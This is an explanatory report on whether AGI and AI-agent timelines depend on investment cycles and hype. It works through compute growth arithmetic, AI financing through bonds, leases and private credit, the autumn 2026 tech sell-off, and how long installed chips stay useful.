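# Do AGI and AI agent timelines depend on investment cycles and hype?

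## What it would mean for AI timelines to be independent of the market

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and researchers, investors and forecasters publish estimates of when they will succeed. These estimates are appearing during an investment boom. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for 2026, mainly on data centres, chips and power.

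Much of that money buys the computing power on which recent progress has depended, and some of it comes from people who expect AGI soon. People disagree about what would happen to AGI timelines if the money stopped. The dispute sharpened in November 2026, when the Nasdaq share index fell 10 percent in a week (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). In *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Pretentious Penguin (2026) asked whether it might be true both that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) was one to five years away if investment continued and that investors were for now unwilling to pay for the computing power it needed.

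### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much capability they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems across ten cognitive domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. A less demanding definition would be met sooner, which leaves less time for a financial downturn to cause delays.

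An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, is an example. Researchers often track agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

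A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, but people usually quote only its median. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when available computing power would match anchors such as the capacity of the human brain. Its median was around 2050, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it also put substantial probability on the 2030s and 2040s. A downturn could extend the late end of such a distribution and barely change the median, so a forecast may have changed even if its median has not.

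An investment cycle is the rise and fall of spending on a new technology. Drawing on the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, Wang and Chen describe a cycle in which an innovation creates new opportunities for profit, credit expands, speculation follows, and borrowers eventually get into financial trouble. Carlota Perez, a historian of technology, placed the financial exuberance in an early "installation" phase, before the technology has spread through ordinary production.

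A bubble is narrower than a boom. Economists split an asset's price into two parts, P = F + B, where F is the value of the cash the asset is expected to earn, discounted for time and risk, and B is the remainder. If B is positive, buyers are paying for the hope of selling to someone else at a higher price. Nobody observes F directly, so a high price is weak evidence of a bubble. A bubble also doesn't prove that the technology is worthless. Many internet companies were heavily overpriced in the late 1990s, yet the internet became central to the economy. Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of it, chiefly highly valued private model developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

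Hype means expectations about AI that go beyond the evidence. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) describes how expectations of AGI stimulate investment and rapid building, and how uncertainty about whether the expected capabilities will appear makes it hard to tell lasting progress from speculation. Hype can also cause progress, because companies can buy working chips with money they raised on exaggerated promises.

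A bust is a lasting fall in AI valuations with a cut in AI spending after it.

### The inputs to AI progress

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the input most plainly connected to money. For the largest models it has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They estimated that the computing for a leading training run cost roughly $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Larger runs also need more data, which developers collect, buy or generate with other models.

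Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, outside the final training runs. Researchers have to try a new training method, usually many times and at several scales, to find out whether it works. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development takes most of AI companies' compute spending, so a company short of cash would have to choose between training its next big model and running the experiments needed for the one after it.

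Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year, with some recent estimates near six times. In one of their examples, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs, has since fallen by about two thirds every year. Effective compute, a single measure of capability, is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A model trained with five times the compute, using methods three times as efficient, has fifteen times the effective compute.

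The last input is researchers, who also cost money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) leaves them out of its main model, on the simplifying assumption that the shortage of compute limits research more than the shortage of people. AI systems now do part of the research. If they came to do most of it, research labour would also depend on chips, and the result could be a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods that produce better AI without needing more hardware.

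### Three claims that go by the same name

People who say that timelines do not depend on the market may mean any of three things.

The causal claim is that a bust would not delay AGI. Whether this is true depends on how much progress would slow without the money that pays for chips, power and salaries.

The evidential claim is that we could learn nothing from a bust about how near AGI is. Investors study AI companies closely and lose money when they misjudge them, so their pessimism might be informative. But a bust is evidence that AGI is far away only if busts are more likely when AGI is far away than when it is close. Some people think the connection is very tight. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* puts this most bluntly, arguing that if language models were a quick path to AGI, there would be no bubble. Anyone who expects AGI later because of a bust must also expect it sooner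 when prices soar.

The behavioural claim is that forecasters do not move their dates when market sentiment changes. This could be true for good or bad reasons. A forecaster may have thought hard about a bust and decided that it would change little, or may be using a model that leaves out investment. Readers cannot tell which from the published date alone.

Either of these claims can be false while the other is true. A rise in interest rates could limit AI companies' access to credit and delay AGI by years, without being evidence about whether the technology works. That would refute the causal claim but not the evidential one. Now suppose that investors sell because new models have disappointed paying customers, but cash-rich companies keep building. Funding for development hasn't fallen, but there is still a reason to expect AGI later than before. In an actual bust, the two effects are likely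 to occur together, and a careless forecaster who adds them up can count the same bad news twice.

### Price falls, halts and cuts

Different kinds of market crash can have very different effects on research. Suppose a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, spent $100 billion this year and plans to spend $250 billion next year. That 2.5-fold increase matches the annual growth rate that Genewein and colleagues give for investment in computing hardware over the past decade. They also estimate that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, improves about 1.5-fold a year.

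In a price fall, the company's shares halve and it still spends the $250 billion. Its shareholders are poorer, but it buys 3.75 times as much new computing power as it did this year, as planned.

If spending growth halts, the company spends $100 billion again next year. Because chips have improved, that buys 1.5 times as much computing power as it did this year. The company's stock of chips would keep growing, though much more slowly than forecast, and commentators might call this stagnation.

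If the company cuts its level of spending to $50 billion, it buys a quarter less new computing power than this year. It is still adding chips, so its total computing power shrinks only if old machines wear out, or the company switches them off, faster than new ones arrive.

A funding shock is a sudden fall in the money available for AI, whether funding is cut or stops entirely. A price fall can cause a funding shock, especially where companies depend on lenders or on selling new shares, but it does not always do so, and a price fall alone is not a bust.

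### Independence as a matter of degree

AI timelines are almost certainly not causally independent of the market, since a large enough loss of funding would slow research by at least a few weeks. It is more useful to estimate the delay, which is how much later AI would reach a given milestone after a market shock than it would have without one. The delay depends on the shock's size, duration and timing.

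*From AGI to ASI* multiplies the yearly gains from hardware improvement (1.5), growing investment (2.5) and better algorithms (3) to get an 11.25-fold annual rise in effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors continued at the same rates, effective compute would still rise 4.5-fold a year.

If the halt lasts two years and investment then resumes its old growth from where it left off, the world loses two years of 2.5-fold growth, a factor of 6.25. Making that up takes about nine months at the full rate of growth in effective compute, so the milestone arrives about nine months late. If investment never resumes its growth, the delay depends on how far away the milestone is. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes a little under three years at the full rate and about four and a half at the reduced one.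 For a millionfold increase, the gap doubles to about three and a half years. People who disagree only about how close AGI is can therefore expect different delays from the same bust.

The date of the shock matters because data centres take time to build. A company that cuts spending after the machines for its next model are running still has all the compute it planned for that model, though it may have lost the model after it. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter started from an optimistic projection of 200 to 400 times more compute for models by 2031 and guessed that a bubble could make that figure as much as three times lower. Compute would still increase roughly 70 to 130 times. The loss would be enormous in dollars, but about four fifths of the expected growth would remain when measured in tenfold increases, the scale researchers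 usually use to track progress.

A weakness of all these calculations is that they assume algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of spending, even though researchers use a great deal of expensive compute to find those improvements.

### The case for independence and the case against

The case for independence is that AI progress may not slow much when share prices fall. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that AI shares can crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers have revenues that hold up fairly well through the business cycle. Even if they did cut back, the effects might take a couple of years to appear, because past spending has already "baked in" a lot of growth in computing power. In the meantime, AI would keep improving as chips became better value and researchers found better methods, perhaps by enough to bring investors back. If the timeline is short, the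 milestone might be reached before computing power ran short. Croucher similarly argues that the technology can thrive even while many of the companies financing it falter.

The case against independence is that AI progress needs unusually large amounts of money. A reader replying to Todd argued that it rests on exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which in turn rests on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A bust would end the growth in investment and probably the growth in people. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash with no good way to invest it, so a shortage of funds would hardly have hurt the product. Whitfill and colleagues formalize the argument in a model where algorithms improve only as fast as growing experiment compute allows. Halving the growth of compute therefore also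 halves the growth of the time horizon, and better methods can't make up for lost funding. The model assumes there is no software feedback loop, so anyone who expects one soon will reject it. Todd also concedes that a crash without a fall in investment seemed more plausible when hyperscalers spent less relative to their revenues and borrowed less to do it.

After considering the computing power already on its way, Todd's reader thought it less likely that falling investment and weaker AI would reinforce each other in a lasting spiral. Todd agreed that if investment in compute fell a long way and stayed down, AI capabilities would advance much more slowly for as long as that lasted.

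## From falling share prices to lower AI spending

A fall in a company's share price reduces its AI spending only if the company finds it harder to raise money or its managers conclude that investors want them to spend less. How quickly that happens depends on where the company gets its money.

### Where the money comes from

The largest source of funding is operating cash, which is what a company's existing business brings in after day-to-day costs. Google earns most of it from advertising, and Amazon from its shops and cloud services. This cash shrinks slowly, over several quarters, and only if customers spend less. According to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital spending this way through 2024. They spent about $380 billion in 2025 and planned roughly twice that for 2026, which put capital spending on course to exceed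 operating cash.

Bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, are the hyperscalers' main source of outside money, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the BIS, the bank that serves central banks. The main hyperscalers borrowed an average of only $28 billion a year between 2021 and 2024, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*. Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (2026) reports that their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025. For 2026 the Bank of England expected more than $305 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Nervous bond investors can stop lending to a weak borrower within days. But those who have already lent cannot normally demand their money back before the bond matures, so a loss of lending stops new projects first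 and affects existing ones only when their debt has to be refinanced.

Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) expected its role in the boom to grow rapidly. Slok (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that this makes the boom more stable, because much of the money comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds that can wait decades for repayment. Bank depositors, by contrast, can withdraw their money overnight. But Apollo is itself a large private lender, and investors who can wait for old loans to be repaid may still decline to make new ones. Slok also compares a pension fund's 20-year horizon with a data centre's 20-year life, but the chips inside become outdated much sooner.

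Leases let a hyperscaler use a data centre without paying to build it. The hyperscaler signs a contract to rent the building or the chips, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta built it through a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that owned 80 percent of the venture. This kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. When borrowing becomes too expensive for owners, they offer few new leases, even to rich tenants.

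Falling share prices most directly affect companies that raise money by selling shares. If a company's share price halves, it has to issue twice as many shares to raise the same sum, and its existing shareholders may object. Start-ups that sell shares privately to venture capital funds are especially vulnerable, since many have no profits to spend instead. They tend to raise money in rounds a year or more apart, so a start-up that was about to raise money when prices crashed may fail, while one that had just done so may hardly be affected. Some AI developers no longer have this problem. Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that Anthropic's listing documents showed its cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026.

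Neoclouds, which buy AI chips and rent them out, are the companies most exposed to a change in investor mood because they have no other large business to support them. Some bonds from CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, recently yielded around 18 percent, while comparable US government debt yielded about 5 percent, according to Prior (2026), in *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%*. Borrowing $1 billion at that rate would cost $180 million a year in interest, so CoreWeave sold $3 billion of shares instead. The trading firm Jane Street bought the shares, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026), a Chinese market report.

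Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also funds its own customers. It put $2 billion into CoreWeave earlier in 2026 and has backed loans for customers' data centres. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a company that spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $1 billion although nobody outside the two companies has paid for any AI. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. Circular financing also means that trouble at one chipmaker can cut off funding for other companies. Nvidia has since said it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support, Croucher reports.

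### What signed contracts protect

A hyperscaler that wants to spend less next year is still bound by leases it has signed for unfinished buildings and by take-or-pay contracts, under which it pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of such obligations and related guarantees at seven large technology companies. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion at eight, including Nvidia and Anthropic, as of the second quarter. Lichtenberg explains that neither sum appears as debt in the companies' accounts because under US rules a company records a lease only when it starts using the asset. The Bank of England also counted slightly more than $4 trillion, but its figure includes debt already issued, so its similarity to the ECB's total is partly coincidental.

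These promises slow spending cuts. The company still owes the rent, so it has to cut spending on things it hasn't yet promised to buy, such as next year's chips or a site where work has not begun.

Companies that sell computing power have customers lined up under contract. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had a backlog of about $132.5 billion in the third quarter and that its chief executive said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle had $664 billion of contracted work still to deliver and was renewing expiring contracts at prices 20 percent higher. Rents for CoreWeave's older chips rose by 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter, which suggests that customers still want the computing power.

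But a backlog of orders doesn't provide the cash for construction. CoreWeave has to buy most of its machines before it can collect rent on them, so even with years of orders it can be unable to build as fast as its customers want. The value of a backlog also depends on whether the customers can pay. OpenAI accounts for more than $20 billion of the orders at the chipmaker Cerebras, according to Prior. If OpenAI ran short of money, it could not honour its contract with Cerebras.

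### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026. Revenue grew by 25 percent and Google Cloud's revenue doubled. But capital spending, mostly for AI, was $51.4 billion, and free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, was minus $9 billion. Alphabet's shares then fell by as much as 13 percent, reducing its market value by $500 billion, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). According to Ma, the shares fell by about 12 percent on 29 October, Alphabet's worst day on record.

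On the Friday, the Nasdaq fell 2.9 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.8 percent, their worst day since June. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Lenders were less alarmed than shareholders. In the same week, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, completed $40 billion of debt financing. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

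CoreWeave's third-quarter results set off a brief recovery in the shares of companies that rent out AI chips, and by 12 November its own shares had gained about 31 percent in a week.

The largest fall came in the week of 16 to 20 November, when the Nasdaq lost 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Anthropic listed its shares that same week, on 19 November. *真的是AI版“次贷危机”？* (马江博说趋势, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the boom, reports that the listing raised about $81.3 billion, the most any company has ever raised in a first public share sale, and that the shares closed 17 percent up on their first day. So investors were still willing to fund frontier AI while the Nasdaq was falling.

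Interest rates explain part of the fall. Ten-year US government bonds were yielding nearly 5 percent and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. High rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what distant profits are worth today. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now if investors discount it at 4 percent a year, and about $61 at 5 percent. Its value falls by 9 percent even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. The analyst Dan Ives, whom Croucher quotes, also blamed the Democratic victories in the midterm elections and a public backlash against data centres.

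Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent in the same week, even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion. The company also had its own problems. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, had resigned as chief executive earlier in the month amid a personal scandal that drew attention from lawmakers and regulators. The board reinstated him on Monday 23 November, and the shares rose sharply.

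By early December investors were distinguishing between stronger and weaker companies. On Monday 7 December shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose, while those in CoreWeave, Oracle and two other providers of AI computing, Nebius and IREN, fell. Nvidia's shares also fell, after it disclosed that its quarterly financial report would be late and that a board investigation into Huang had found problems with the company's financial controls. Prior reported on 8 December that markets expected another rise in interest rates that week.

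### Spending plans after the sell-off

The largest companies had still not announced any cuts. At the end of October, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion, for a total of up to $828 billion. Microsoft said its spending would accelerate. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that only Microsoft, of the five, had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

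However, the companies gave this guidance before the November fall. It shows that they were willing to keep spending through a bad week in October, but not how they reacted to a much worse week in November. They will not publish full results again until early 2027.

Analysts revise their forecasts more often. In early December, Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, cut its forecast for neocloud spending between 2027 and 2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. Its analysts blamed expensive financing, slow permits and construction delays, and saw no weakening in demand. They cut their forecasts for the hyperscalers much less, by 11 percent for Microsoft and 2 percent for Amazon, according to the Taiwanese news report *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026).

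The neocloud cut comes to about $515 billion over four years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives analysts' consensus forecasts for the hyperscalers, which add up to roughly $4.6 trillion over the same period. If those forecasts held, the cut would remove about 9 percent of the two groups' combined total, ignoring any overlap between them. This is a funding shock for CoreWeave and its rivals, but a modest revision to AI investment as a whole.

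The forecast growth rate matters more. Bloomberg Intelligence expects combined spending by neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40 percent in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. Spending would then nearly stop growing, though at a level far above today's. The sell-off may not be the cause, because some analysts expected the same slowdown months earlier. In July the bank UBS forecast that hyperscalers' spending would grow by 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is also nearly flat after 2027, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year.

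The research firm TrendForce was more bullish. On 14 October it predicted that nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese, would spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The investor Stephanie Link was more pessimistic, saying on television on 11 November that data-centre spending to 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, down from Link's earlier projection of $7 trillion. An off-the-cuff remark deserves less weight than a published model, but even the lower figure would pay for several more years of building at close to the present rate.

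As of 8 December 2026, AI shares had fallen sharply and the weakest borrowers were short of money, but the hyperscalers had not cut their spending, so this was not yet a bust.

### Nvidia's earlier falls

AI shares have fallen sharply before. In a 2024 post warning that AI stocks could crash, Todd wrote that Nvidia had fallen 60 percent in 2022, more than 50 percent at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and more than 50 percent in 2018. Daily closing prices support the 2018 and 2022 figures. Nvidia fell about 56 percent between early October and Christmas Eve 2018, and about 63 percent between the start of 2022 and October of that year. In February and March 2020, however, it fell only about 38 percent.

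The mistake does little harm to the argument, which also rested on option prices. These implied annual volatility of about 60 percent for Nvidia, from which Todd calculated that the shares had about a 15 percent chance of losing more than half their value in a year. That estimate is reasonable, and it doesn't assume a bubble. Changes in share prices are usually measured in logarithms, where a halving is a fall of 0.69. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 a year, the chance of a fall at least that large is about one in eight, or closer to one in six after the standard adjustments for interest and compounding.

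Todd also thought a bubble was possible. Spending on AI chips made sense only if revenue from AI software reached hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. If revenue failed to double in some year, investors might sell, even while the technology was still improving quickly.

Spending held up well after the two more recent falls. In Vanguard's series, hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $131 billion in 2021 and $159 billion in 2022. After Nvidia's share price collapsed in 2022, spending fell 3 percent to $154 billion in 2023, then rose to $241 billion in 2024. The series begins too late to cover the 2018 fall. It is also a rough guide to AI budgets because it counts all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses.

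A crash in share prices could still reduce AI spending. The 2020 fall lasted only weeks. In 2022, rising interest rates and weak demand for graphics cards were hurting Nvidia, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which gave the hyperscalers a new reason to buy chips. Nobody has yet seen how the hyperscalers respond when investors lose faith in AI itself.

### Todd's reply and the move to debt

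Todd expected a crash to lengthen timelines modestly by reducing the capital available for AI. A 50 percent fall in AI shares might push back Todd's estimate for transformative AI, a milestone close to AGI, by a couple of years. That figure combines the effect of lost funding with the evidence a crash might give about how fast businesses are adopting AI. A shift that is modest for a forecast of 2045 would be large for a forecast of 2029.

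The reader who replied that AI progress was unusually sensitive to investment was questioning the causal part. Todd's answer, that shares can crash while spending holds, accurately describes 2022 and 2023. But in those years hyperscalers paid for nearly everything out of operating cash. They borrowed an average of $28 billion a year between 2021 and 2024, about a sixth of their capital spending. The Bank of England expected $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about two fifths of the $777 billion in capital spending that Vanguard gives for that year. These ratios are rough because the sources may not count the same companies and some new bonds only replace old ones. They also leave out the leases. Still, the shift towards borrowing is large, and Todd has acknowledged it.

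A market fall can also cut AI budgets through debt. Shareholders can be wrong about a company for years without affecting its ability to pay for a data centre, but a company that needs to sell bonds every few months has to keep its lenders confident. The ECB warned in November that disappointing news about AI adoption could hurt earnings expectations and spread losses from one kind of asset to another. Hidden obligations would make this worse, because if earnings disappointed, the debt behind the leased data centres would gradually appear on the hyperscalers' own balance sheets and hurt their credit ratings. Lenders would then charge more just as the companies had less cash. Lichtenberg reports that the gap between yields on hyperscalers' bonds and yields on safer debt has already widened.

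Alphabet's third quarter gives an idea of how much spending would survive if companies could raise no outside funding. Capital spending of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9 billion imply that its operations brought in about $42 billion. To spend no more than that, Alphabet would have had to cut its capital spending by about 18 percent, to a rate of about $170 billion a year, and by more if it wanted to keep paying dividends. For the hyperscalers as a group, operating cash and capital spending are now roughly equal, so a complete closure of the capital markets would probably hold their spending somewhat below the 2026 level. Todd's reply therefore still holds as a claim that spending would not collapse, but no longer as a claim that it would keep growing, because much of the planned increase to more than $1 trillion a year depends on outside funding.

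That estimate assumes that the hyperscalers' customers keep paying, but a recession would hurt advertising and cloud revenue too. The estimate also fits some companies badly. Oracle's debt had reached about 2.5 times its sales by July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn*, and Oracle has much less cash of its own to fall back on than Alphabet or Microsoft.

A complete closure seems unlikely. The five largest US builders paid only about $10 billion in interest in 2025, which is very little compared with their earnings. Chicago Booth's stress test of AI lending found possible losses of up to $140 billion, but these would fall mostly on investors outside the regulated banking system, so a repeat of the 2008 banking crisis looks unlikely. Even the ECB, which warned about what would happen if hyperscalers' earnings fell short of expectations, accepted that they had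 broadly kept pace so far.

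## From spending to computing power

If the hyperscalers cut their spending, AI developers would not lose computing power immediately or in the same proportion, because existing chips would keep running and new ones would keep improving. The effect of a cut depends first on how much of the past growth in computing power came from higher spending and how much from better chips.

### How much of the growth comes from money

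Growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance gives the growth in the computing power a company buys. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) uses this to estimate what would happen if AI companies stopped increasing their spending. It tracks the largest training systems, meaning all the chips that train one model together. Their computing power is given here in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 older chips, equivalent to some 7,200 H100s. The leading systems of 2024 had 100,000 H100s. For 2026, Nesov expected about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, based on the data centre then under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. That is roughly 160 times the computing power of the 2022 system, or growth of 3.55-fold a year.

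Nesov projected a 2,000-fold increase in computing power between 2022 and 2028, or about 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance accounts for about 1.4-fold of this annual growth, which leaves about 2.5-fold for spending. If spending levels off, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Because growth compounds, any given increase would then take about 3.7 times as long, which is the ratio of the logarithms of 3.55 and 1.4. The next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until 2050.

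*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled a larger dataset, covering 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware costs doubled every year. Performance grew more slowly than in Nesov's figures, but spending again explains about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending stayed level, performance would take four times as long to double.

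Both rates are lower than the fivefold annual growth in training compute because developers have also been training each model for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that training times for leading language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying 2.5 for spending, 1.4 for price-performance and 1.4 for longer training gives 4.9. Training times will soon stop growing, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and, on current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. Unless they add chips faster to compensate, growth in training compute will then fall from fivefold to about 3.5-fold a year, even if spending keeps growing at its current rate.

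### Forecast costs and actual costs

Nesov expected the Abilene system to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts it at $31.2 billion in November 2026, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Nesov's forecast of computing power was very good, but at the forecast price per chip, that much would have cost only about $23 billion. But Abilene is only one site. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which covers chip sales as a whole, finds that price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Most of the improvement came in a single jump, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips after mid-2024. At 1.49-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years instead of 22.

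The projection for 2028 was a $140 billion system with about 15 million H100-equivalents, which Nesov called borderline plausible. Companies are not on course to build one that large at a single site. The biggest planned data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 gigawatts, which would cost about $100 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, to have 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, less than a third of the projected 15 million.

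Until now the largest sites had kept up. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to about 16 million in November 2028. A site that size takes around two years to build, so one due in late 2028 should already be under construction. Developers could still reach 15 million by training one model across four sites the size of Shackelford, but if they don't, growth will have slowed before any bust.

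By 2030 the cost reaches $770 billion, about two thirds of what analysts expect all the hyperscalers combined to spend that year. Nesov thought nobody would pay that much unless AI had become far more capable by then. The estimates are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. In an earlier version of the calculation, Nesov estimated that the 2030 system would cost $900 billion and that computing power would grow 3.3 times more slowly once spending levelled off.

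### Objections to the 22 years

Part of what AI companies spend on chips is profit for Nvidia, which it might have to give up in a bust. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that this could make data centres 30 to 60 percent cheaper, and Nesov accepted the upper figure as a limit. An H100 system cost about $49,000 per chip including networking and buildings, and perhaps $31,000 of that was margin. But Nvidia can give up its margin only once, and a 60 percent price cut would buy 2.5 times as much computing power for the same money. Ordinary gains in price-performance would deliver that in less than three years, so lower margins shorten the 22 years by only about three. Google would gain even less, because it designs its own chips and already avoids much of Nvidia's margin.

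Another reader did the calculation from the supply side. The computing power of a training system depends on how much computing a given area of silicon can do, how much silicon factories produce for AI, and what share of it goes into one system. The reader estimated that these were growing 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year, or about 3.3-fold combined. The share going into one system cannot grow forever, but factories would keep expanding after a bust. The reader guessed that chip output would then grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, so computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year. That makes the slowdown 2.8-fold instead of 3.7-fold and cuts the 22 years to about 17. The reader was unsure whether chip output could grow by 30 percent a year for that long.

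Nesov's 22-year estimate assumes that spending stays flat after inflation for two decades, which is unlikely in a growing economy. If it rose by 10 percent a year instead, computing power would grow 1.54-fold a year, almost exactly the supply-side figure, and most of the gap between the two estimates would disappear. More pessimistically, price-performance may itself depend on spending. Chip designers pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stopped growing for years, chips might improve more slowly too.

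### Chips already installed

Developers work with the whole stock of chips that still run, and after years of rapid growth that stock is large and young.

Suppose purchases of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for chip sales since 2024, and that chips last five years. The latest year's purchases then make up about 60 percent of the total stock of computing power. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power the next year, the stock grows by about 80 percent with flat spending and about 40 percent with half the spending. Even if buyers bought nothing, the stock would be only about 5 percent smaller after two years and 15 percent smaller after three, because so few of the chips are old. Most of the decline would come in the fourth and fifth years, when owners retired the chips bought just before the bust.

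The investor Michael Burry disputes the five-year life. He argues for three years or less, because new chips are so much better that old ones lose their value. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains the arithmetic behind this view in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would fetch about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if customers could buy as many of the newest chips as they wanted. But the newest chips were in short supply, and AI developers were signing two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. The shortage has kept old chips valuable, but a bust might end the shortage.

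Even so, owners would have little reason to switch their machines off. xAI's Colossus, the largest system in the dataset Pilz and colleagues compiled, drew 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 10 cents an hour per chip. Including the purchase price, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, so a rent of 50 cents an hour would bankrupt an owner who had borrowed to buy it. But someone who bought the chip cheaply from that owner could run it at a profit.

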